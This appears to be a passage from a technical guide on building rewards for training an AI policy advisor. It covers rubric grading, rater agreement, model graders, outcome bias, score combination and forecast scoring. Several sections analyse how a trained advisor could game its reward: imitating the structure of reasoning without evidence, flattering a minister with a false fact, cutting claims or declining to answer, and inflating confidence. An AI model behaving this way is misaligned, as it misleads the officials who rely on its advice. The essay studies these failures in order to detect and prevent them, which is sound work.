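| Argue clearly and logically | Why silence points to resistance |
| Explain any change of judgment | Why last month's memo expected support |
| Make accurate judgments | Whether the ministry was in fact resisting |
| Use visual material where appropriate | Probably nothing in this case |

A grader needs to know the answer to the question only to apply the standard on accuracy, and can apply the other standards on the day the advisor writes the memo.

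The CIA has also reviewed its own papers after publication. Analysts with decades of experience examined thousands of them for its Quality Evaluation Program. They found factual errors, such as figures for national income per head that were wrong by a factor of ten, but also faults that could have passed a fact-check. One paper listed factors that were likely to produce a bad outcome but did not mention that the same factors had been present when things went well. This is the same error as treating silence as a sign of resistance without checking how often the ministry stays silent about bills it supports.

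The New Zealand panel that Yeabsley describes grades recommendations as well as analysis. Under its earlier criteria, the panel checked whether a paper gave reasons for rejecting credible alternatives, stated the limits of its evidence and made recommendations that followed from the analysis. Now one reviewer scores each paper from 1 to 5 and writes down the reasons. The panel then discusses every paper, and its members mark some a second time. A score below 3 means the agency should not have sent the paper out.

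Discussion helps the panel to be consistent, but the final scores cannot show whether the reviewers would have agreed independently. More than 40% of recent papers also received the same score, 3.5. This clustering is tolerable for a panel but a problem for GRPO and similar training methods, because a group of answers with identical scores provides no training signal. Yeabsley finds no sustained improvement in average scores over 16 years, despite much training and central guidance. He notes that changing standards of assessment may have affected the trend.

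### How far raters agree

Marcoci and colleagues ran what they describe as the first empirical test of the ICD 203 standards. They used 27 reports on invented intelligence problems that readers could solve from the information provided. Postgraduate students in London graded the reports as poor, fair, good or excellent on every standard except the one on changes of judgment. In one experiment, 41 students had about half an hour to read the rating guide. In another, 36 different students also spent 45 minutes in small groups, agreeing on grades for a practice report.

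The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which compares the variation among ratings of the same report with the variation across all ratings. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and they considered anything above 0.60 good. They also compared the students' scores with ratings from experienced evaluators who knew the problems well.

| | Guide only | Guide and practice |
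|---|---|---|
| Agreement among three raters | 0.294 | 0.612 |
| 95% confidence interval for agreement | −0.330 to 0.654 | −0.101 to 0.894 |
| Correlation with the experts' ratings | 0.293 | 0.614 |

Practice seems to have helped, but both confidence intervals include zero, and two features of the design may have exaggerated the gain. The second experiment used the 13 reports on which raters had agreed least in the first, so agreement would probably have risen somewhat by chance. Students who had practised together also graded the same report, so if one group became lenient and another strict, their reports would seem to differ more than they did.

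Agreement improved on the treatment of uncertainty, alternatives and implications, but not on the description of sources, the accuracy of judgments or the logic of the argument, which a designer would probably care about most. Marcoci and colleagues also found that individual raters were unreliable even after practice, and they recommend that teams assess reports.

The study does not show whether reports with good scores contain more accurate judgments. Even the standard called "makes accurate judgments" was scored as "unclear", "conditioned" or "unconditioned", which describes how the writer stated the judgment, not whether it was right. Marcoci and colleagues quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who called the belief that good process leads to accuracy "a massive institutional bet". One historian of intelligence has reported that a few studies found such a link, but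 Marcoci and colleagues did not have access to them. A developer could test for this link by grading the reasoning behind an advisor's forecasts before the outcomes are known, then comparing those grades with the forecasts' Brier scores.

### From a rating sheet to a reward

A rubric is a written list of criteria by which a human or a model grades an answer. To use one as a training reward, the developer gives each criterion a weight, and a grader, usually another language model, marks each criterion from 0 to 1. If *s*ᵢ is the mark on criterion *i* and *w*ᵢ its weight, the reward is

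*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ.

Suppose the advisor writes two answers about the ministry's silence. In answer A, the advisor writes that the silence probably signals resistance, although the ministry might be waiting for new figures. In answer B, the advisor gives the record of past bills, puts the chance of resistance at 40%, and concludes that the ministry is more likely to be waiting.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
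|---|---|---|---|
| Separates what the ministry did from what it may mean | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives another explanation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Says how likely the interpretation is | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cites evidence that favours one explanation over the other | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Answer B scores 1 and Answer A scores 3/6, or 0.50. If all four criteria had equal weight, A would score 0.75 despite offering no evidence. If the last criterion said only "discusses the evidence", a lenient grader might give A full marks, and the two answers would then tie whatever the weights.

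A weighted average also lets an advisor make up for missing evidence with good presentation. One alternative is to require a minimum mark on every criterion for each grade. Marcoci and colleagues compared such a scheme with a simple sum and found that raters agreed less when minimum marks were required. Before practice, agreement was about zero with minimum marks and 0.294 with the sum. After practice, it was 0.491 and 0.612. The samples were too small to show which scheme is better in general, but a rubric tested with one scoring rule may not be equally reliable with another.

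### Financial research reports

Two benchmarks published in 2026 use rubrics to grade long financial reports. Such reports resemble policy memos because the analyst describes a company, explains its results, forecasts its earnings and recommends buying, holding or selling its shares.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from four AI research agents, built on models from 2025, with reports from two professional firms on the same 25 American companies. It graded four qualities from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), including two that concern reasoning, assumptions and analytical depth. To do well on assumptions, a report must state them openly, justify them with past data or comparable companies, and show what happens if they are wrong. For analytical depth, it must explain causes, distinguish them from correlations, address counterarguments, and tell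 investors what to do under which conditions.

Grading one report took a human expert tens of hours, so the team looked for a model that could do the grading. They compared three models with human experts on 32 AI-written reports.

| Model used as grader | Agreement with experts | Correlation with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31.2% | 0.16 |

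All three models worked from the same guidance as the experts, so a good rubric does not guarantee that a model will grade well. The agreement figures are not corrected for chance, and the gap between the top two models is much smaller when measured by correlation. The team also used the same small sample to choose GPT-5 and to measure its agreement, which tends to make the chosen model's agreement look higher than it is.

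The professionals scored 3.73 for depth on reports that followed one firm's format, and the best AI agent, Google's, scored 3.00. The professionals scored only 1.91 on assumptions, slightly below the Google agent's 2.00, so an advisor trained to imitate professional reports might learn to leave its assumptions unexplained. A rubric for reasoning cannot replace a fact-check. The Google agent had the best overall grade of the four agents for these qualities, 2.31, but its cited sources supported only 69.6% of its claims. OpenAI's agent had a grade of 2.02, and its sources supported 86.0% of its claims.

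*FinReasoning* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on financial tasks in Chinese, one of which was analysing business events. Two of the models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, graded all the analyses, including their own, on 12 criteria, such as whether the causal chain was complete and whether the argument was balanced. Two experts reviewed a tenth of the graded samples, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.76. This suggests that experts can apply the criteria consistently, but it does not show how closely the model graders matched them. The two graders' scores had a correlation of 0.94, though as with fact-checkers, such agreement could come from shared mistakes. The graders also mildly favoured models from their own families.

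All these figures come from answers by models that had not been trained against the grader. Such training reinforces whatever earns a high score, including the kinds of answer that the grader overrates. A grader that agrees with experts on ordinary reports could therefore agree with them much less after a thousand training steps. The developer should have experts regrade new answers as training continues.

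### Reasoning in form only

An advisor that trains on a rubric may learn to write answers that look like good reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the model answers in FinReasoning to a fixed plan, with a framing sentence, a causal chain of three steps and at least one counterpoint in each. Experts checked that evidence supported the claims, but an advisor could easily learn to follow the plan without the evidence. It might write that the subsidy made young workers cheaper, so firms hired more of them and youth unemployment fell, although the recovery may also have helped. This answer has the three steps and a counterpoint, but the advisor could write it whether the scheme had created 30,000 jobs or none.

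Some of the results are consistent with this problem. DianJin-R1-7B, a small model trained for finance, scored 70.8 for its analyses, ahead of the much larger Qwen3-235B at 67.6. But it scored 20.7 for finding and correcting errors in financial texts and 30.9 for working with data, while the larger model scored 43.7 and 69.1. Zhu and colleagues conclude that financial training teaches models to imitate the language of the field while they still struggle to reason about it. The scores are weak evidence for this conclusion, because DianJin-R1-7B lost many of its points for working with data by failing to produce a valid answer.

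Developers can test a grader with pairs of answers that have the same structure but different evidence. One version of the memo could say that the ministry had stayed silent about 60% of the bills it later opposed and 30% of the others. The second version could give 60% for both and keep the conclusion. The silence is then no longer evidence of resistance, so the grader should give the second version a lower mark. If it gives both the same mark, it is grading their structure and ignoring the change in evidence. Developers can test the advisor by making the same change in the documents it reads and checking whether its conclusion changes.

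### Telling the minister what he wants to hear

A grader may also prefer an answer because it is what the reader wants to hear. ICD 203 includes relevance to the reader as a criterion, and the New Zealand panel's earlier criteria began with "customer focus". Both are reasonable, but a grader who knows that the minister wants to extend the scheme may mistake agreement for relevance. The risk is greatest if ministers grade the answers themselves, for example by rating each memo they receive.

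Human analysts have felt the same pressure. Marcoci and colleagues recount a case from before the Iraq war about Curve Ball, a source central to the claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons plants. The only US intelligence official to have met him raised doubts about his credibility. A CIA official replied that the war would happen whatever Curve Ball had said, and that those in power probably did not much care whether he knew what he was talking about, but still thought a sentence or two of warning was due.

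Yeabsley describes advisors who handled this pressure better. After New Zealand's change of government in late 2023, some agencies gave ministers their reasons against a policy and then explained how best to carry it out if the ministers chose it anyway. A rubric could reward each part separately. The advisor would then earn credit for serving the minister's choice without pretending that the evidence supported it.

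To test for flattery, a developer can request the same memo twice, saying once that the minister hopes to extend the scheme and once that he hopes to close it. The evidence is the same, so the advisor's estimate of the scheme's effect and its interpretation of the silence should not change. The grader should not know which option the minister prefers when it assesses those parts, and needs to know his aims only when it assesses the recommendation.

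### Separating the aim from the advice

The memo recommends extending the scheme for a year at a lower rate. This one sentence depends on an aim, on the predicted effects of each option, and on how much the minister would give up to achieve the aim. To separate them, suppose the advisor makes these estimates for next year:

| Option | Cost | People kept out of unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Extend at the current rate | 400 million | 10,000 |
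| Extend at a lower rate | 200 million | 7,000 |
| Let the scheme lapse | 0 | 0 |

The lower rate costs about 28,600 per person kept out of unemployment. The current rate costs another 200 million and helps 3,000 more people, or about 66,700 for each of them. The advisor can now rewrite the recommendation:

- If the aim is to keep as many young people as possible out of unemployment, extend the scheme at the current rate.
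- If the aim is to save money, let the scheme lapse.
- If the aim is to balance the two, and the minister would pay between 28,600 and 66,700 per person, extend it at the lower rate.

The original sentence assumed a price in that range without saying so. Most of the new version can be graded:

| Part of the recommendation | How to grade it |
|---|---|
| The scheme cost 400 million last year. | Fact-check |
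| The lower rate would keep 7,000 people out of unemployment. | Tests for causal claims |
| Youth unemployment will be below 13% in December if the scheme continues at the lower rate. | Brier score, if the minister chooses that option |
| The lower rate is the best option between 28,600 and 66,700 per person. | Arithmetic |
| The advice covers the aims and options that matter. | Rubric, with help from officials |
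| Keeping one person out of unemployment is worth 50,000. | No grade, because this is the minister's choice |

The predicted effects can determine the recommendation. If the lower rate kept only 4,000 people out of unemployment, it would cost 50,000 per person, while the current rate would cost 40,000. The lower rate would then never be the best choice, because anyone willing to spend enough per person to justify it would do better with the current rate. Two ministers with different values could both reject the memo's advice for this reason. A grader can therefore sometimes fault a recommendation without taking a side on values.

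Writing recommendations this way creates new problems. An advisor could avoid commitment by listing a dozen aims with a different option for each. If the minister has already stated an aim, the rubric should require the advisor to apply it and name one option. The choice of aims is also a judgment. The list above leaves out 26-year-olds who may lose jobs to subsidized 24-year-olds, and an official might notice the omission when a model grader would not. The grading scale may also need to change. The sheet that Marcoci and colleagues used gave 3 points to an unconditional judgment and 2 to a conditional one, so it would penalize the rewritten advice for stating its conditions.

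### Sound advice with a bad result

The result of a recommendation is an unreliable measure of its quality, because good decisions can have bad results. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described other people's medical decisions and gambles to students, along with the results. The students understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. Across five studies, they judged decisions more favourably when the result was good, for example by rating the thinking as better or the decision-maker as more competent. Students who were asked whether results should count said they should not, but the results still affected their ratings.

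A reward based on results would build this bias into the training. In the earlier example, extending the scheme gives the minister even odds of gaining 100 million or losing 60 million. Extending is the better choice, but it loses money half the time, and the advisor would lose reward each time it did. Luck evens out over many decisions, but with these payoffs it would take about 125 independent decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting that extending is better than letting the scheme lapse. Few governments make that many similar decisions, and one recession could distort the results of dozens of them at once.

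Haque and colleagues' benchmark shows that such grades can be unstable. They counted a "buy" as correct if the share price later rose and a "sell" as correct if it fell. Over six months, OpenAI's agent was right 76.9% of the time, while the professional firm with the high score for depth was right 53.3% of the time. In the comparison with the other firm, the professionals were ahead, 83.3% to 71.4%. Each figure rests on at most 50 reports from the same two quarters, so a movement in the whole market would affect most of them. An agent that always said "buy" would look skilful in a rising market. The agents also wrote their reports after the professionals had written theirs, with instructions to use only sources that predated the professional reports. Their citations almost always complied, but the agents may still have seen later news.

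A developer can still use the results to score the forecasts inside a recommendation, such as a 50% chance that the scheme will succeed, along with many other forecasts. Whoever grades the choice itself should see only what the advisor could have known at the time. This is easy to arrange for a human who has not followed the case, but harder for a model grader, which may have learned the result in training.

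### Official documents as reference answers

When there is no reference answer, some researchers use what officials wrote instead. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asked them to write the most likely official justification for each. A model grader then scored the answers from 1 to 5 against the proposals' original explanatory memoranda. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged above 4.6 for overall closeness, and three Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.00.

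The grader never gave a score below 3, and it tended to score longer answers higher (correlation 0.56). The three leading models wrote about twice as much as the others, or more, so length may explain part of their lead. Lucau and Voicu report no comparison with human graders. They found that Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the right kinds of argument but got more details wrong than the GPT-5 models, such as by inventing article numbers.

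The models came closest on procedural changes and laws that put European Union directives into effect, which averaged 4.53. They did worst on politically unusual proposals, which averaged 3.93 and included one that set aside money for a particular religious institution. For these, the models produced plausible reasons from general templates, without information about the politics behind the proposal. A minister who asked why a rival party had proposed a law would probably care most about such cases.

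Close agreement with a memorandum shows that a model can reconstruct how a law's sponsors defend it, which is useful for drafting. It does not show that these were the sponsors' real reasons, that the law will work, or that parliament should pass it. A model could score 5 by predicting the sponsors' case for a bad law. An advisor trained on this reward would learn to argue for whatever proposal it received and, if Sarewitz is right, would seldom lack true facts to cite.

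*Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) uses recommendations instead of justifications, with 493 drawn from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. Two annotators paired each recommendation with the evidence behind it and dropped any without a clear link. Models then read the evidence and wrote their own recommendations. A model grader compared these with the published ones on a three-point scale. Five experts with policymaking experience also graded a sample of 240 for several qualities, including relevance to the evidence.

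The distinction between relevance and agreement matters because a published recommendation may not be the best response to the evidence. In one child-protection case, the reviewers wrote that staff should have explored the family's key relationships and that a genogram (a diagram of family relationships) would have helped. The published recommendation was for a seven-minute briefing on gut feelings and professional curiosity. An advisor who recommended a genogram would follow the evidence more closely but could get a low mark for agreement. Edwards and colleagues say that writing such recommendations can be a biased process and often produces poor ones.

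Agreement with a published recommendation shows that a model can propose what reviewers in the field tend to propose. This may be enough for routine work, where the aims are settled and the usual remedy is sensible. But it is a poor reward for a memo on a disputed policy, because it would penalize the model for finding a better option than the published one.

Developers can still use official documents to write rubrics. A rubric based on the child-protection review could require the advisor to recommend a way to address the missing family history, specify who will act and by when, and explain why the action should prevent the same failure. Later reviews of the same agency may show whether staff still overlook family history. Developers could then score the advisor's prediction that the remedy would work, even if the reviewers chose a different one.

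## Combining the scores and testing the trained advisor

A single memo can receive several scores. The designer can use a checker to verify the cost of the wage subsidy, a Brier score to grade the forecast about the opposition once parliament has voted, and a rubric to grade the interpretation of the finance ministry's silence. GRPO compares answers using one number for each, so the designer has to combine these scores or train on them separately.

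### Three ways to join the scores

Let *F* be Meta's factuality term, the number of supported claims divided by one more than the number checked, and let *J* be a judgment score between 0 and 1. A weighted sum gives each answer a reward of *F* + *wJ*, where *w* sets how much judgment counts. A threshold gives no reward to an answer below a minimum factual precision and a reward of *J* to any answer above it. With separate training, the developer rewards only factuality on fact-seeking prompts and only judgment on advisory prompts.

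Two memos show the difference. The first contains sound judgments, but one of its four checkable claims is false, so *F* is 3/5, or 0.60, and *J* is 1. The second contains four checkable claims, all true, and no judgments, so *F* is 4/5, or 0.80, and *J* is 0.

| Method | Sound judgment, one wrong fact | Perfect facts, no judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
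| Threshold at 70% precision | 1 | 0 |
| Threshold at 90% precision | 0 | 0 |
| Separate training, advisory prompt | 1 | 0 |
| Separate training, prompt labelled fact-seeking | 0.60 | 0.80 |

Under a weighted sum, the first memo scores higher only if *w* is above 0.20, the difference between the two factuality terms. The method's main advantage is that the wrong fact lowers the reward at any weight. But good judgment can offset a false claim, as extra facts can a missing recommendation.

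A threshold stops good judgment from making up for too many errors, but its effect depends on where the designer sets it. At 70%, the first memo passes despite its error. At 90%, both memos score zero, so training treats them the same. The threshold also counts every factual error equally, so it would be better to apply a strict threshold only to the facts that a judgment depends on.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training problems, uses a gradual version of the threshold. It multiplies the secondary scores by *F* × σ(*F*), where *F* measures how correct the answer is and σ is the logistic function. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 when *F* is 0.3 and 0.47 when *F* is 0.7. For the first memo it would be 0.39, so that memo would win only if *w* exceeded 0.52.

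Separate training gives a clear signal about judgment on advisory prompts, but it does not penalize the wrong fact there. The developer has to hope that accuracy learned on factual questions carries over to memos. The weakness of FLAME's approach is that the second memo scores higher if a classifier labels the minister's question fact-seeking.

### Four answers and a small bonus

Suppose the model writes four answers to the minister's question, with factuality terms of 0.50, 0.60, 0.67 and 0.80, and only the first contains useful judgments. A bonus of 0.1, the weight Meta gave to relevance in its main model, raises the first answer to 0.60, which ties with the second but is still 0.20 below the fourth.

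| Weight on judgment | First answer's reward | Group mean | First answer's advantage | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.64 | −0.14 | Fourth |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.07 | Tied for third |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.69 | +0.01 | Second |
| 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.72 | +0.08 | Tied for first |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.74 | +0.16 | First |

The first answer's reward exceeds the fourth's when the weight passes 0.30. Training starts to make the first answer more likely at 0.19, where its reward equals the group mean. Below 0.19, each update makes this answer, the only useful one, less likely, even though its reward includes a bonus.

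These figures assume that the judgment score is always right. Suppose instead that the grader misses the good judgments 20% of the time and gives each of the other answers an undeserved bonus 20% of the time. The first answer's average bonus is then 0.6*w* larger than any other answer's, so the first answer has the highest average reward only if the weight exceeds 0.50. Even then, it gets the highest reward in only 41% of groups, because the grader must credit it and none of the other three for that to happen. A higher weight would not change that percentage, but each mistake would change the reward more. Random mistakes average out over many updates, so the developer can reduce their effect with more samples or more graders.

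Bias in the grader does not average out. Suppose the grader adds half a mark to any memo that agrees with the minister, and the advisor can produce agreement by misreporting one of four facts. The false fact lowers *F* from 0.80 to 0.60, while the agreement adds 0.5*w*. This lowers the advisor's total score at a weight of 0.30 but raises it at any weight above 0.40. The weight needed to overcome the grader's noise would therefore teach the advisor to flatter the minister with a false fact. A designer should improve the grader before raising its weight.

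### When one score swamps another

A score's influence depends on its weight and on how much it varies within a group. In the four-answer example, the factuality terms have a standard deviation of 0.13, while a bonus of 0.1 for one answer has a standard deviation of 0.05. If few forecasts have resolved and only one prompt in ten has a judgment score, the fact-check alone determines the updates on the other nine. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper about converting music into programs, notes that when rewards are summed, a component with high variance can dominate even if the others have substantial weights.

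*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) normalizes each score before adding them, subtracting the group's mean for that score and dividing by its standard deviation. The first answer then gets −1.13 for facts and +1.50 for judgment, a total of +0.37. The fourth gets +1.25 and −0.50, a total of +0.75. The fourth still has the highest total, but training now favours the first as well, and the original size of the bonus no longer matters.

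Normalizing enlarges a judgment score that is mostly noise as readily as an accurate one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also made forecasts too extreme in experiments by Ye and colleagues. A designer could instead divide all Brier scores by one fixed number, which would adjust their scale without favouring extreme forecasts.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether weights can set priorities among rewards. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model learned to meet the length limit much more easily than to answer correctly. Cutting the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on the share of overlong responses to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The largest reported change was 1.3 percentage points.

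Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With separately normalized scores, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

Checkable facts are probably the easier reward for an advisor. The mathematics result therefore suggests rewarding additional facts only when the judgment is good enough, which is the reverse of the usual threshold. A designer could use both rules. The memo would first have to get right the facts on which its judgments depend. It would then be scored on judgment, and further facts would add to the reward only if that score was high. In the mathematics work, though, a program could mark answers right or wrong. If the judgment grader is unreliable, the second rule would spread its mistakes to the reward for facts.

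*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* gives an example closer to written advice. It combines a reward for covering a checklist of facts (recall), a reward for getting those facts right (precision) and a truthfulness score for all claims. A separate reward for general quality has a fixed weight of 0.1. The table shows results for a 14-billion-parameter model on LongFact, a set of questions that need long factual answers.

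| Recall weight | Precision weight | Truthfulness weight | Supported claims | Win rate for overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 70.4% | 94.6% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 76.1% | 49.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 79.3% | 36.8% |

The win rate barely changed while recall had some weight, then fell by almost half when recall had none. The quality reward did not prevent the drop. A judgment score with a weight of 0.1 might be just as weak beside a strong fact-check.

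### A calibration reward that became a second fact-check

In one study, joint training made two rewards measure almost the same thing. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to split its answers into claims and give each one a confidence *p* between 0 and 1. In the joint version, each claim earned

*z* + [1 − (*z* − *p*)²] − *ε*,

where *z* is 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, and *ε* is a fixed charge per claim. The first term rewards correct facts. The term in brackets is a reversed Brier score, intended to reward honest confidence. But about 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9, and the calibration reward closely followed the factuality reward throughout training.

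The formula helps explain this, because the term in brackets equals *z* when *p* is 1 and so rewards correctness a second time. Stating an honest probability still scores higher, but only slightly. For claims that are right 90% of the time, the bracketed term averages 0.91 if the advisor states 0.9 and 0.90 if it states 1. Replacing a wrong claim with a right one at full confidence adds 2 points. GRPO also compares whole answers that contain different claims, so differences in correctness hide the much smaller differences in calibration.

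Liu and Wang's remedy is to train confidence first. They have another model correct only the statements of confidence in the original model's answer, then use DPO to train the original model to prefer the corrected version. Both versions make the same claims, so the preference concerns only confidence. They then use GRPO to improve factuality, but mask the words that express confidence so that the factuality reward is not applied to them.

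The table gives their results on FactBench, a set of questions that tend to provoke false claims. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct claim has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Training | Correct claims | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before calibration training | 78.1% | 0.200 | 0.605 |
| Joint reward, version with the highest AUROC | 83.9% | 0.188 | 0.621 |
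| GRPO on calibration alone | 78.5% | 0.197 | 0.602 |
| DPO on calibration | 82.5% | 0.214 | 0.648 |
| DPO, then masked factuality training | 84.4% | 0.195 | 0.667 |

The full remedy was best at telling correct claims from wrong ones (AUROC), but its Brier score was slightly worse than that of joint training. Liu and Wang give AUROC more weight because a model can get a good Brier score by assigning every claim the average accuracy. That is a fair reason, but a minister who reads "70%" also needs the number to be right. The improvement in AUROC came from the matched pairs, since separating the two objectives and using GRPO on calibration alone left it about where it had been.

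A policy advisor would need a modified version of this method. Liu and Wang required every claim to be objective and verifiable, which rules out most judgments. Their finished system also drops claims with confidence below 0.8, so it would delete a 70% forecast that the opposition will back the bill. A developer could leave out that filter and keep the masking. The factuality reward would then apply only to words that state checkable facts, and a judgment score would apply to sentences that contain judgments. This would prevent a correct budget figure from raising the reward for a careless forecast in the next sentence.

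### All claims or nothing

A very strict factual score can also lead the advisor to leave out facts that its judgments need. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave a long answer 1 point if a checker found every claim in it supported and 0 otherwise. They subtracted up to 0.2 each for bad formatting and thin content.

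This reward favors answers with few claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims earns the point 77% of the time, compared with 36% for 20 claims and 13% for 40. The penalty for thin content is too small to offset this. A five-claim answer averages 0.57 even after the full penalty, while a detailed 20-claim answer with no penalty averages 0.36.

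The models learned to write fewer claims. On LongFact, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no false claims rose from 38% to 73%, while the average number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7. On questions about supplied documents, the average fell from 8.5 to 4.2. The trained model also declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions, and the accuracy measure counts an answer without claims as correct.

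The checker's instructions exempt opinions, so a recommendation may carry no risk. But they require a clear supporting passage for every factual sentence, so a memo could lose its whole reward over one causal claim stated as fact. The advisor could avoid this by deleting the claim or rewording it as an opinion, but either way the minister would learn less about the evidence.

Much the same team later tried softer rewards in *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026). For each question, they wrote a checklist of the points a good answer should cover, then compared ways to combine it with the all-or-nothing score. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B.

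| Reward | Answers with full support | Checklist score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| All-or-nothing support | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| 50% support, 50% checklist | 25.8% | 0.480 | 23.0 |
| 50% support, 40% checklist, 10% relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |

Both weighted sums improved on the original model in support and coverage, but they raised support much less than the strict reward did. A second model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, did better with equal weights. 49.9% of its answers were fully supported, close to the 51.2% under the strict reward, and its checklist score was 0.457 instead of 0.163. The loss of support from using a softer reward therefore varies from model to model. Wang and colleagues also argue against multiplying the two scores, but their main results do not include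 a reward that does this.

These checklists specify what information to cover. Someone designing a policy reward could add items such as "explains whether the scheme caused the fall in unemployment", but would then need a grader who can judge the explanation.

### Forecast scores that arrive months later

The developer cannot compute a Brier score in June for the forecast that youth unemployment will pass 14% by December, so it should log the forecast and the evidence the advisor had. By December the model may have changed so much that its old answers are a poor basis for updating it. The developer can instead have the current model forecast the same question from the logged evidence and score the new forecast immediately, provided the model has not seen the outcome in training.

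The developer should wait for a deadline to pass and then score all the forecasts that share it, rather than score each forecast as it resolves. Suppose the advisor gives each of 100 different events a 30% chance of happening within a year, and is right about the odds. After six months, perhaps 15 of the events have happened. None of the other 85 forecasts can resolve as "no" until the deadline, so every resolved forecast is a "yes" and the advisor's probabilities look far too low. Training on those 15 would teach it to overestimate probabilities.

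In the meantime, the developer can train the advisor on past questions with known outcomes, check its new forecasts for consistency, and use a rubric to grade the research behind them. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a model with such a rubric and without using outcomes. The model divided its research into stages, and a judge model marked each stage for search, evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping. The reward for a stage was the average mark, between 0 and 1, or −1 if the stage contained a serious fault such as a fabricated fact or an invalid probability. This is a factual threshold applied to each stage, so a serious fault fails that stage rather than the whole answer.

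Chai and colleagues trained one version with GRPO and another with PPO, an older reinforcement learning method. On 229 questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, the Brier score was 0.192 before this training, 0.176 after GRPO and 0.151 after PPO. On 126 Polymarket questions, the scores were 0.162, 0.160 and 0.147, compared with 0.134 for the human benchmark. On a third benchmark, FutureX, only the GRPO version improved. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a developer can improve forecasts before their outcomes are known.

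Chai and colleagues also examined 150 research records for 30 questions and found that forecasts based on research with errors were right about as often as forecasts based on research without them. They conclude that outcomes cannot reveal faulty reasoning. But the finding could instead mean that some of these errors do little harm, in which case a rubric that penalizes them would waste training effort. Comparing rubric marks with Brier scores across many resolved forecasts would help to decide between these explanations.

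### Acceptance tests for the finished advisor

A high training reward is not enough to justify deployment. Amatya and colleagues used each method's reward to score the answers from every method they had reproduced. The scores were inconsistent with each other and with the benchmarks, and FLAME's reward ranked the original model's answers above FLAME's own. The developer therefore needs tests that were not used in training, with limits set before anyone sees the results. The limits below are suggestions, and high-stakes advice may need stricter ones.

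| Test | Result that should stop deployment |
|---|---|
| Claims of each type, before and after training | Any type of judgment falls by at least 10% compared with the shuffled-score control |
| Filler claims | Their share of all claims rises by more than 5 percentage points |
| Attributed judgments | The share of judgments in the advisor's own voice falls by more than 10 points |
| Forecasts with probabilities | Fewer than 84% of forecasts have one, or the probabilities no longer separate likely events from unlikely ones |
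| Blind expert comparison | The 95% confidence interval for the trained advisor's win rate extends below 45% |
| Decisions with and without advice | Officials with the advice do no better than officials without it |

The counts should come from the displacement test and be reported separately for each type of judgment. If an advisor drops two forecasts and adds two vague interpretations, the total stays the same, but the minister learns less about what will happen.

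For the filler test, officials can mark the claims they could delete without affecting the decision. The attribution test needs more care, because it is often useful to know what others think, such as what the statistics office forecasts. If the advisor reports someone else's view and then says whether it agrees, coders should count the judgment as the advisor's own. The test should catch an advisor that has learned to quote columnists instead of giving its own judgment.

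The 84% limit comes from the Canadian intelligence unit, whose analysts gave numbers for that share of their unconditional forecasts. An advisor could meet it by giving everything a 95% probability, much as Liu and Wang's jointly trained model did with its claims. The developer should therefore also check the probabilities against the outcomes of events that have resolved since training.

For the expert comparison, the developer should collect real questions from officials and have the original and trained models answer each one. Policy specialists would read the two memos in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the one they would rather give to a minister. Several specialists should judge each pair, because individual raters are unreliable. If their preferences split evenly across 400 independent questions, the confidence interval runs from about 45% to 55%,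 so an advisor as good as the original could just pass. With 100 questions, the interval runs from about 40% to 60%, and the same advisor would fail because there were too few questions.

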